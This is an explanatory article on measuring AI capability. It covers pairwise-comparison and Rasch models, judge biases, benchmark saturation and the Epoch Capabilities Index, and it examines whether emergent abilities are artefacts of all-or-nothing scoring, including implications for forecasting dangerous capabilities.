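Suppose system A beats system B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model A's ability is ln 3, or about 1.10, above B's. If B also beats system C in 75 of 100, A is 2.20 above C, and the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. A judge using a one-to-five rubric might give all three systems a 5.

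Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with a different unit. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 1.10 is about 191 Elo points. Zhong and colleagues used an extension of the model that allows for ties.

Judges agree much more when they compare answers than when they score them with a rubric. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o-mini's. With unlimited questions, a single judge's comparisons would reach a reliability of 0.986, while rubric scores from the six current judges would reach between 0.80 and 0.93. Some of the 12 systems were weak ones from 2023, but the reliability of comparisons was still at least 0.95 without them.

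Even then, small differences can go undetected. With 500 questions and one judge, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 10.1 percentage points, larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons.

A system also won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found the opposite in MT-Bench data, where the judges favoured the second answer. They add such preferences to the model:

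P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B).

Here γ is the advantage of coming first, and λ is the judge's preference for a particular system. The estimated preference for systems from the judge's own family is 0.411. If two systems are equally good and only one is from the judge's family, that system has a 60% chance of winning when position makes no difference. This figure calls for caution because GPT-4 was the only judge, and favouritism by one judge looks the same as systems from its family really being better.

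The model also assumes that all systems lie on one line, which circular preferences would contradict. Wang, Song and colleagues found contradictions in 15.2% of groups of five answers when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Most involved ties, for example when the judge called A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. The rate fell to 4.4% when they added up the judge's probabilities from both orders of presenting the answers, instead of recording a tie when its two verdicts differed.

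### Strict judges and unequal steps

The many-facet Rasch model keeps the marks but doesn't treat them as equally spaced numbers. Katoch and colleagues give it in this form:

P(score = k) ∝ exp(Σₘ₌₁ᵏ (θ − δ − α − τₘ)), with scores counted from k = 0.

In this model, the log-odds of a score of k instead of k − 1 are θ − δ − α − τₖ, where θ is the system's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, α is the judge's severity, and τₖ is the threshold for moving from score k − 1 to score k. Like the ordered-probit model, this model can estimate unequal steps between scores from the data.

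In a hypothetical example, a scale from 1 to 5 has thresholds at −3, −1.5, 0.5 and 4, and all questions have a difficulty of 0. System A has an ability of 2, and a strict judge with a severity of 1 grades it. System B has an ability of 1.5, and a lenient judge with a severity of −1 grades it.

| System | Ability | Judge's severity | Expected score | Expected score from a judge of severity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
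| A | 2.0 | 1 | 3.61 | 3.93 |
| B | 1.5 | −1 | 4.06 | 3.78 |

B has the higher raw average because its judge is lenient. The model can correct for this if both judges score some of the same answers, which shows how much stricter one judge is than the other.

The thresholds show the range of ability each score covers. For a judge of severity 0, a 3 is the most likely score for abilities between −1.5 and 0.5, a range of 2 units, and a 4 is the most likely score for abilities between 0.5 and 4, a range of 3.5 units.

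Severity often matters little because, when the same judges grade every system, a strict judge lowers all the scores and mostly preserves the ranking. The biggest error on MT-Bench comes from judges favouring particular systems, and correcting that requires a separate term like λ. Neither this model nor Bradley–Terry can give a finite ability to a system with a perfect record, and percentage scores of 100 have the same problem.

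Katoch and colleagues combined both models so that ratings and comparisons help estimate the same abilities. On MT-Bench, this reversed the order of about 10% of pairs in the plain Bradley–Terry ranking. The true order on MT-Bench is unknown, but in simulations with a known order, the combined model usually came closer to it than plain averages or win rates did.

### When averages reverse a preference

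Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that an average of ratings can favour the system that the rater likes less. Their argument concerns human raters but applies equally to AI judges. Suppose a rater values each text at some amount u between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to get a rating. Rounding then adds r = rating − u to each text. If X is better than Y on average, Y still gets the higher average rating whenever

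average u of X − average u of Y < average r of Y − average r of X.

For example, suppose every story by X is worth 3.0 and gets a 3. Half of Y's stories are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. X's stories are better on average, at 3.0 against 2.6, but Y's get the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3.0, because rounding raises only Y's scores.

This can't happen if the true averages differ by a full point or more. It is also unlikely if both systems' answers vary widely in quality, because rounding up then adds about half a point to each system's average. The risk is greatest when the averages are close and each system's answers vary little in quality, as may well be true of the leaders in a crowded ranking.

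Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested ratings on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected five preferences based on earlier research, such as larger models over smaller ones. Average ratings from 1 to 5 matched two of the five. When the raters instead read a fixed number of stories from two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer one source, the results matched all five. Rounding may not be the cause, because the second method also avoids other problems, such as some people giving higher marks than others.

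They don't recommend going back to comparing single answers either. A system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails catastrophically.

### When both answers are bad

Katoch and colleagues point out that comparisons also can't show when both answers are bad. If two chatbots both recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, the judge may prefer the one that explains it more clearly. With a rubric, the judge can give both answers a 1.

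The Bradley–Terry formula has the same gap because it uses only differences in ability. Adding 10 to every θ leaves all its predictions unchanged, so no particular rating means "good enough". Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a minimum standard, and a five-point scale can provide one if the rubric defines which answers are unacceptable. Crowding at the top of the scale doesn't matter for that purpose. Zhong and colleagues keep their rubric scores partly to distinguish a real difference in quality from a lead within a group of uniformly strong or weak models.

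An answer of known quality can also serve as a standard if it is included in the comparisons. Zhong and colleagues included hypotheses drawn from the experts' original documents as an anonymous entry. The judge ranked this entry fourth out of 16, behind three of the models. In a safety test, the entry would have to be an answer that experts had already approved as safe, and the judge would have to compare the answers on safety alone.

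## Percentage scores near 100 and the Epoch Capabilities Index

When every question has one right answer, nobody has to choose a mark, but the score is still bounded and changes in fixed steps. On a benchmark of n questions, the share of correct answers changes in steps of 1/n, so each question on a 100-question benchmark is worth one percentage point. The score can't go below 0% or above 100%, and the usable range is often narrower. A system that guesses at random on questions with four options scores about 25%. If the answer key is wrong for 4% of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores about 96%.

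As with Likert items, adding questions makes the steps between possible scores smaller but doesn't change the minimum or maximum. MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 16,000 questions, has steps of less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but two systems that know every answer still tie at 100.

### A benchmark that filled up in two years

The research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but had predicted only 32% for the end of that year.

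The best score is now only six points below 100%. A slightly better model might score 96%, and a vastly better one can score at most 100%, so a chart of the scores will flatten even if models keep improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release.

### From a percentage to a distance

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, models each answer in terms of the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question in place of the opponent.

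Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly the score rises with capability. It is high if the questions are about equally hard, since a model that can answer one can then answer most of them, and low if they range from easy to very hard. Epoch AI uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in.

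We can convert a score back to a distance by solving the formula for C − D, which gives ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score as a fraction. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% is a gain of 0.04 units, while going from 98% to 99% is a gain of 0.70. The first gain raises the odds of a correct answer from 1 to 1.04, while the second raises them from 49 to 99 and halves the number of mistakes. FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 25% is 2.8 units and its rise from 25% to 94% is 3.9, so the second rise is three times as large in points but only 1.4 times as large in units.

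Small errors in an answer key matter a lot for scores near the top. If 4% of FrontierMath's answer key were wrong, a score of 94% would be about 98% of the attainable maximum, and the distance would be 3.85 units instead of 2.75. That correction is as large as the step from 50% to 75%. If evaluators know the ceiling and the guessing rate, they can replace the score with (score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code, and clips negative results to zero.

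At 100% the distance is infinite. No finite capability fits a perfect score best, because raising C always brings the predicted score closer to 100%. As with a grader's unbroken run of 5s, the data give only a lower limit. With 100 correct answers out of 100, we can be about 95% confident that C − D is at least 3.5. Ho and colleagues keep their estimates finite with a penalty that pulls extreme values towards zero. If a model had perfect scores on every benchmark it took, the penalty would determine its estimated capability.

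### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A model that scores 100% on an easy benchmark may score 50% on a harder one, so several benchmarks can measure a wider range of ability than one can. To put the benchmarks on one scale, we need some models that were tested on more than one of them. In this invented example, two models were tested on both benchmarks.

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
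|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| 3 | 92.4% | 27% | 2.5 |
| 4 | – | 88% | 4 |

We set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The first three models' scores on it then determine their capabilities. Models 2 and 3 are 0.5 units apart in capability, and their scores on the hard benchmark differ by 1 in log-odds, so that benchmark has a slope of 2. Its difficulty is 3, and Model 4's score of 88% on it implies a capability one unit higher, at 4. We can then compare Models 1 and 4, which have no benchmark in common, and predict that Model 4 would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

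If Model 3 had scored 93.4% on the easy benchmark instead of 92.4%, the same calculation would put Model 4 at 4.6. A one-point difference near the top of an old benchmark can change the size of the units higher up the scale. This effect is smaller when the benchmarks have more models in common.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer results, and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. As in the ordered-probit model, the scores can't determine the zero or the unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a 2019 common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

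On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI has since changed the zero and the unit so that GPT-5 scores 150. It puts GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 162.5. The uncertainty is about three points either way, so their order is far from certain.

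For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explains 81% of the variance in scores on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models score higher than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, so a single number misses real differences between models. Splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight without adding data. The newest benchmarks also probably look harder than they are, because nearly all models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. The joined scale has no fixed top, but it can only separate strong models if people keep adding benchmarks that are hard for them.

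### Where the distances come from

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the index is an interval scale only by assumption. The link function turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score, and by choosing the logistic curve, Ho and colleagues decided in advance how much capability each step in score represents. A different curve would change those amounts, and the next table compares three curves with the same slope at 50%.

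| Change in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Straight line, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 90% to 91% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.31 | 1.22 | 0.04 |
| 99% to 100% | infinite | infinite | at least 0.04 |

These curves fit benchmark scores almost equally well. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a clipped straight line, which explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. In principle, results near the ends of the curves could show which one fits better. Chess ratings switched from the normal curve to the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. But Lewis considers AI benchmarks too noisy near their ends for a similar test.

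The index also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted and stretched, so choosing a better curve wouldn't be enough. Without that assumption, we could transform capability with any strictly increasing function, adjust each benchmark's curve to match, and get the same predicted scores. The scores would then determine only the order of the models. Mokken scaling doesn't assume a shared shape, and so it gives an order without distances.

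One unit of the index multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. If all the slopes were equal, the factor would at least be the same on every benchmark. Applying Michell's demand for evidence of quantity to AI, Lewis adds that even with equal slopes, the unit would be one of success at answering maths questions, for example, and not of ability in maths.

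The distances also don't match some people's impressions. When Ho and colleagues included older data, GPT-4 scored 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored 1.0 units above GPT-4, although many users had found the second improvement less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the older estimates are unreliable, or that people noticed the second jump less because many models were released in between. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the distances come from the statistical model's assumptions.

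Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, because replacing index scores with ranks gives a similar chart. The scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks contain no distances, so the high correlation shows only that the models are spread fairly evenly along the index, not that the distances between them are right. Ranks are also a poor measure of progress. One large upgrade to the best model raises the top rank by 1, but releasing the same improvement in a hundred small steps raises it by 100.

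### Benchmarks built for current models

Lewis thinks the index has a similar problem, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If progress slowed but each new benchmark measured finer differences than the last, scores on the new benchmarks would still rise quickly. The formula can correct for this by giving those benchmarks steeper slopes, but the correction is accurate only to the extent that all the curves have the same shape.

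In the index data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suits reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis suggests that the index may have tilted towards what these models do well.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

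Epoch AI later compared four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of maths benchmarks. It found none in the fourth, WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Lewis treats WeirdML as a rough control, since it is a single benchmark, but calls this evidence far from conclusive. Real acceleration could produce the same pattern, and the older benchmarks may have low slopes because recent models score near the top of them.

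We can't settle the dispute from the order of the models. If we count each unit above the April 2024 level as half a unit, the models stay in the same order, but the acceleration almost disappears. This recoding is milder than some that Bond and Lang allowed for happiness.

Losing the distances between scores could affect a safety judgement. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* report that Anthropic used an index of this kind to track progress when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. A company needs only the order of the scores to find that a new model is more capable than one already in use, but it also needs the distances between them to find that progress has sped up, which might be a reason for stricter precautions.

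### What the index can still predict

The index can be used to make testable predictions even though the distances between its scores are doubtful. Ho and colleagues used it to predict time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithms of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Combining benchmarks therefore captures something that most of them miss on their own. This result doesn't show that either the index or the time horizon has equal units, and Lewis suspects that both have the same distortion.

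Forecasts are a harder test, and a straight line fitted to the index up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. In its later study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to early results and compared their predictions with later results. For the three measures that had accelerated, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test doesn't determine the growth rate.

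Ho and colleagues also repeated their fit with 100 random selections of benchmarks. The yearly improvement mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But a change that affected most new benchmarks would also affect most random selections, so the repeated fits don't address Lewis's point about the tilt.

Some uses of the index don't need the distances between scores. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. We can find the lag in months by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score, and rescaling the scores doesn't change that date as long as their order stays the same. The 8-point gap depends on the link function, so the lag in months is the better measure for a government that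 wants to know how soon a dangerous ability may become freely available.

### Scales anchored in the tasks

Defining the units by what a task requires also gives them a meaning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduces 18 rubrics for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5+". GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

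The levels reflect how few people can answer the question. At level 4, a random sample of 10,000 people should almost always include someone who can answer it, and each further level needs a sample ten times as large. A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

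This ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower that share to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change the ability either, whereas adding models to the Epoch Capabilities Index can change every model's estimate.

The levels also help predict success on individual questions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor based on the levels gave the first a higher chance of success 81% of the time on new kinds of task and 75% on new benchmarks. For a language model trained on the text of the questions, the figures were 79% and 69%.

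The link-function objection still applies in part. A level has a meaning outside the statistical model, but Zhou and colleagues used the tenfold step between levels as a rule of thumb, and GPT-4o assigned the levels from written descriptions and examples. Zhou and colleagues call the result a ratio scale, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3. Rarity alone doesn't justify this, because people who succeed at level 6 are a thousand times rarer than those who succeed at level 3. Tasks that few people can do may also be easy for a machine, much as Lewis's imagined bat scientist finds that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar.

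The labels also have a ceiling, because every question from level 5 upwards gets the same one, and the collection contains few good questions at those levels. Some models still have abilities above 5, because Zhou and colleagues extended a logistic curve beyond the labelled levels and pulled it towards zero success at level 20. They propose a second rubric for questions from level 5 to "10+". At level 10, the scale could no longer be anchored to a human sample, which would need ten billion people, more than are alive.

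*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formal theory in which evaluators would separate what they observe directly from what they infer, and would have to make clear how their claims about capability depend on the scales they choose. The paper outlines a research programme but doesn't supply a unit of capability.

### Whether ability has an upper limit

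The logistic formula treats ability as unbounded, but some abilities have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a careful player never loses and can only draw against an equally careful opponent. If we rank players by their results against the best possible opponent, many children share the highest possible rank. A test that gives its top score only for perfect play therefore loses nothing above its ceiling, yet an item-response model would still assign infinite ability to a player with a perfect score.

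Lewis describes a similar effect in chess engines, although they are not known to play perfectly. The best engines hardly ever make a clear mistake, so they mostly draw against each other from the normal starting position. Tournaments therefore start games from positions where one side already has an advantage. This separates the engines, much as harder questions separate models at the top of a benchmark. Lewis asks whether these games still measure how good the engines are at chess, since they would never have reached those positions by themselves.

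Even perfect players can differ in their results against weaker ones. In noughts and crosses, four of the eight possible replies to a centre opening avoid a forced loss, but only one of the eight replies to a corner opening does. A perfect player who opens in the corner will therefore tend to beat beginners more often than one who opens in the centre, although neither ever loses.

Any fixed set of questions with definite answers has a maximum score, but there are always larger problems to try in programming and mathematics. Limits on time and computing power presumably bound what any real machine can do, but nothing suggests that those limits coincide with 100% on a current benchmark. Evaluators can find out whether a benchmark's ceiling hides differences by giving harder questions to the systems that tie at the top, even if they don't know whether ability is unbounded.

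## Sudden jumps in ability produced by all-or-nothing scoring

Scores near 0% hide differences between weak models, as scores near 100% do for strong ones. If a larger model then scores well, its ability seems to have appeared suddenly. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether models' abilities really jump this way or the scoring only makes them appear to.

### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One of its examples is arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 1% of three-digit additions right, compared with 8% for a model with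 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

Another example was Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the model's design was at fault. PaLM, a model of the same general design with three times as many parameters, later beat chance.

Wei and colleagues had already suspected that the scoring contributed to the jumps. On six tasks, small models gave correct answers steadily higher probabilities as scale increased, even while their scores stayed flat. The researchers considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on tests that require a single choice, where partial credit isn't an issue.

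### Ten symbols, all of them right

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives a formula for how all-or-nothing scoring could produce sudden jumps in ability. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰.

| Probability per symbol | Average symbols right, out of ten | Probability that the whole answer is right |
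|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Increasing per-symbol accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 adds two correct symbols and raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. Increasing it from 0.8 to 0.99 also adds about two correct symbols, but raises the success rate by 80 points.

If we treat each sum in the addition figures as three digits, the cube roots of 1%, 8% and 80% give probabilities per digit of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. Accuracy rose by 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by 19 between the last two. The probability per digit rose by 0.19 and then by 0.13 per doubling, so it did not accelerate. The conversion is rough because some sums have four digits and errors are not independent. For example, a model that got every digit right in 60% of its answers and every digit wrong in the rest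 would also have p = 0.6, but it would succeed 60% of the time however long the answers were.

To link p to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the error measure −ln p falls as a power of the number of parameters N. For an answer of L symbols,

accuracy = exp(−L × (c/N)ᵃ), with c and a positive.

Multiplying by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a). On the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, the curve for ten symbols is therefore the curve for one symbol shifted to the right, and it is no steeper. If a is 0.5, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to reach the same success rate on ten symbols as on one. Improvement on the longer task looks sudden because the flat part of its curve lies among the sizes that people have tested.

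Raising p to the tenth power, like applying the logistic function, keeps the models in the same order and changes only the distances between their scores. Whether progress looks sudden depends on those distances, so two people can agree on the order and still disagree about whether there was a jump.

### Small test sets

Evaluators lose information when a test has too few questions to detect a tiny success rate. If a model's true success rate is 0.006, the chance that it answers all 100 questions wrong is (1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. For a weaker model with a true rate of about 0.001, the chance is about 91%, so the two models tie at zero in about half of all such tests.

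If an evaluator counted correct symbols on the same 100 questions, the models would get about 600 and 500 of the 1,000 symbols right, a difference of 4.5 standard errors if errors are independent. With all-or-nothing scoring, the evaluator would need about 500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the better model answer even one question fully correctly, and about 3,100 for the weaker model.

### The three tests of 2023

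Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

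Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the graph of the larger test uses a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Both points are fair, but neither changes the finding that the small models' true accuracy was above zero even though they had scored zero. A more serious limitation is the 26-fold gap between the two largest models, which had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. No choice of metric could show how the ability developed between those sizes.

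For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They looked for jumps by dividing the range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any jumps. Exact string match and a multiple-choice grade of 1 or 0 accounted for more than 92% of the jumps in a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand.

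That percentage would also be high if most tasks used those two metrics, so rescoring is better evidence. The jumps by Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. According to Berti and colleagues, this check covered only three tasks. They also think the survey's threshold for a jump, a ratio of 100, was too high. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a ratio of only 8.5.

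Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. As networks that compress and rebuild photographs got larger, their average error fell smoothly. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on single characters, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they had to get three out of three right.

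These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but it may not have created every reported one. The paper claims only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages".

### Sampling until a success

Another way to detect tiny success rates is to collect more answers to the same questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called PassUntil, described in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. A model answers a question repeatedly until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers stop at 100,000 attempts, which is enough to detect rates of around 0.00001.

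The estimate for a single question is rough, and with r = 1 it is too high on average. At a true rate of 0.001, the average of 1/K is about 0.007. This bias largely cancels when the same procedure produces both the prediction and the result, but it matters to anyone who needs the rate itself.

Hu and colleagues derived the same curve as Schaeffer and colleagues, success = exp(−cN⁻ᵃ). Plotting ln(−ln(success)) against ln N gives a straight line, so they could fit the line to small models and extend it. They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion, fitting each question separately.

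| Task | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs), first training mix | 5.987% | 5.990% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second training mix | 4.402% | 4.279% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% | +19% |

The 0.05% error in the first row must be partly luck, since the other errors are much larger. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the fit. The Emoji Movie result is impressive even with its 19% error, because people had cited this task as an example of a sudden jump. With a single attempt at each of 100 questions, the 2.4-billion-parameter model would score zero about 77% of the time.

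The method did not make everything predictable. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, success grew faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no success in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that combining steps that each follow the formula slows growth as the hardest step becomes the bottleneck, so a need for several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. They suggest that a model may contain several ways of solving a task, and that models rely on a better one as they grow. This explanation fits the curves, but they had no direct evidence for it from inside the models.

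PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing already succeeds a quarter of the time.

### Jumps that remain

The main reply was Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval and a set of maths word problems, models of every size scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

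Du and colleagues still found a threshold on the two exams when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved earlier, but it stayed no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. After the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping, but a late start is just as hard to predict, because a forecaster has only a flat line to extend before the threshold.

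*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and three wrong options 1% each, with the rest going to other text, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right option 6% but one of the wrong options 8%, so it chooses wrongly even though the right option's probability has tripled.

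They measured this effect on five model families. On a science test, the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the available options, the share of questions fell to only 40%. Using the Brier score, which is continuous, didn't restore the correlation. A continuous metric is therefore not enough to make results predictable, which weakens the more hopeful reading of the 2023 paper.

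Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 study, compared models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine settings such as a network's starting values. The models' results fell into two groups, successes and failures, even under a continuous measure of error. Berti and colleagues report that in a later version of the study, with 200 to 250 training runs per model size, the chance of success rises smoothly with size. A developer who trains one model at each size may therefore see a sharp jump or a gradual improvement, depending on chance.

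Berti and colleagues also report a study by Sun and Wang of 1,186 and 4,569 public models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. That doesn't rule out jumps in individual model families, since averaging over families that jump at different sizes gives a smooth curve.

By late 2026, few researchers claim that the choice of metric explains all reported jumps in ability, or none of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that it explains only some. It is still unclear which of the others reflect a real change inside the model.

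### When only complete success counts

Hu and colleagues also object that smoother metrics can measure the wrong thing. Someone who needs a working program gains little from one with 90% of its symbols right, and wants to know when the whole program will work.

Counting only complete cyberattacks can make a smaller gain in ability look like a sudden jump. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, as The Decoder reported. The completion rate rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose by less than half.

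The step counts would have given some warning, but they would not have predicted the success rates well. If all the steps were equally hard and every attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 would finish about 46%. The actual rates were 0% and 30%. Some of the later steps may be much harder than the rest, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

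A low success rate matters more if an attacker can try again. At 0.6% per attempt, 500 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. For an attacker who can check the result and retry with little effort, PassUntil's K is the number of attempts needed. If the first failure would raise the alarm, the relevant measure is the success rate of a single attempt.

### Forecasting a dangerous ability

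A zero on an all-or-nothing test is weak evidence that a dangerous ability is far away. In the example with ten symbols, a model with p = 0.6 looks incapable, while one with p = 0.9 succeeds a third of the time. A developer that adds safeguards only after the first complete success will have no time to prepare.

Evaluators can get earlier warning of a jump by scoring the parts of a task or sampling many attempts. They can then extend the trend and convert it into a rate of complete success, but this conversion magnifies errors. If they expect the next model to get each symbol right with probability 0.9, give or take 0.05, its chance of getting ten symbols right could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A forecast for a dangerous ability should therefore give a range, and planning for the middle of that range would be unwise.

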